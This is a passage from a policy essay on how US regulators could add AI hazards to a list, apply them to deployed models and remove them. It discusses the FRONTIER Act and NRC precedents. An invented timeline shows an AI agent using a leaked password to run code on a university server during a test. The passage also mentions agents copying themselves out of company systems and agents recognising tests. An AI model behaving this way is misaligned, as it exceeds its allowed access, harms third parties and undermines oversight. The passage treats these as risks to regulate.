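Mehta's proposal comes closest to a procedure for extending a list. For example, it suggests adding a separate reporting category for agents that copy themselves out of a company's systems, once this has been demonstrated enough times. According to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on the ROOT CAUSE board's findings, so the board could supply good evidence for additions.

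The FRONTIER Act would give officials a strong emergency power but leave them with a fixed list. An official could set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and would have to review them every year. But the frameworks deal with "catastrophic risk", which the bill defines by a list of routes to harm much like California's. The secretary could not use the emergency power to stop the hypothetical medicine shortage, even if it seemed imminent.

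The strongest objection to interim powers is that a government could abuse them, for example by blocking releases on criteria that developers haven't seen and so can't challenge. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) says that the Trump administration already prevents releases on "unspecified criteria". Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) objects that the administration reportedly finalised a framework for frontier models in August without publishing it.

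Published grounds and short time limits would reduce this danger. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, the secretary could renew a final order under the FRONTIER Act only after making a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. A combined rule could keep those protections while letting the agency add hazards to the list.

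Both the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act were still bills in late November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for safety legislation, but says divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain.

### Models already in use

A regulator could exempt existing models from a new entry, apply it to them immediately or give their developers extra time to comply. It could also require a cost test like the one in the NRC's backfit rule. An exemption is the easiest option for customers, but it could leave the most widely used models without protection.

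Sudden changes can cause harm. Shutting down a model that hospitals rely on, for example, might be more dangerous than leaving it running for another month. The regulator can often avoid this choice by restricting only the dangerous use. The FRONTIER Act allows orders that apply to particular users, purposes or means of access. For hazards in the safety-case tier, the regulator could weigh costs before requiring changes to existing models. For the few scenarios with prescribed tests, it could set a deadline for every model and consider costs only when deciding how much time to allow.

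Developers can change software faster than a utility can rebuild a reactor, but they can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. An order under the FRONTIER Act would normally cover modified versions of a model, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them. It might not bind someone else who has a copy, so regulators need to look harder for hazards before a developer releases a model for download.

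### A test for removing a hazard

A hazard could leave the list when someone shows that it no longer matters, or automatically on a set date unless the regulator renews it. Automatic expiry keeps the list short, but a busy or reluctant regulator could let an important entry lapse. The American rule on aircraft impacts will expire automatically unless the NRC extends it.

A lack of accidents isn't enough to justify removing a hazard from the list, because the safeguards may have prevented them. The developer should have to show that the hazard couldn't cause more harm than the limit allows even without the safeguards, or that another entry covers it fully. Two independent teams could check the claim, and the regulator could move the entry from prescribed tests to safety cases for a year before deleting it.

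Companies may object that this makes removal too hard and keeps them testing for obsolete dangers. They can argue for removing a hazard by presenting evidence that it adds little risk, which is how the NRC justified dropping its original hydrogen requirement in 2003.

Regulators can also shrink coverage without removing any hazard from the list. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could raise but not lower the computing and financial thresholds that determine which models and developers the law covers. If a new method produced dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to extend the law to cover them.

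### An illustration: an agent acts on an outside system

In this invented example, the United States has adopted a combined rule and given an agency the powers described above. The list covers cyberattacks by malicious users, but not an AI agent that acts on outside systems during a test.

| Date | What happens | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March 2028 | An agent that is supposed to fix a software fault finds an open connection, uses a leaked password and runs its code on a university's server | None, because nobody has noticed |
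| 4 March | The developer's staff find the login; the university's costs come to $40,000 | The developer stops the test and warns the university |
| 6 March | The developer reports the incident | The agency begins a one-week check because the agent affected an outside system |
| 13 March | The agency finds that no listed scenario fits | It opens a full review, due by 4 May, and tells other developers to search their logs |
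| 20 March | The agency judges that another incident could happen soon | It issues a 45-day order that bans outside connections when developers test similar agents |
| 10 April | Two other developers report similar logins | The agency adds the near misses to its evidence |
| 28 April | Experts describe how such a login could disable hospital networks | The agency adds the hazard to the safety-case tier from 4 May, using the emergency exception |
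| 1 July | Developers submit their safety cases | Reviewers reject one that assumes the agent can't recognise a test |
| 1 September | The agency proposes the 300-run test | It allows 180 days for comments |
| 30 April 2029 | The agency finishes answering the comments | It sends the final rule for White House review |
| 30 July 2029 | The agency publishes the rule | New models must pass the test from this date |
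| 30 October 2029 | The extra time for existing models ends | Every covered model must now pass |

Full coverage takes almost 20 months, 11 of them between the draft test and the published rule. That is still faster than the nuclear additions described earlier. But the interim order applies 17 days after the incident, and developers have to defend their precautions within four months.

The process could fail on the second day if nobody reads the logs, because then there would be no report or review. This is a realistic risk, since OpenAI was not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face. The developer's lawyers might also argue that an incident during a test doesn't count, as they could under the Kill Switch Act.

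The decision on 28 April is the hardest to defend. The university lost $40,000, while the threshold in the state laws is $1 billion. The agency has to conclude that the same behaviour could plausibly cause a disaster, and the developers could hire experts who disagree. Three near misses at three companies make the agency's case much stronger than one would. If the other two developers had not had to search their logs, the agency might have treated the first login as one company's mistake.
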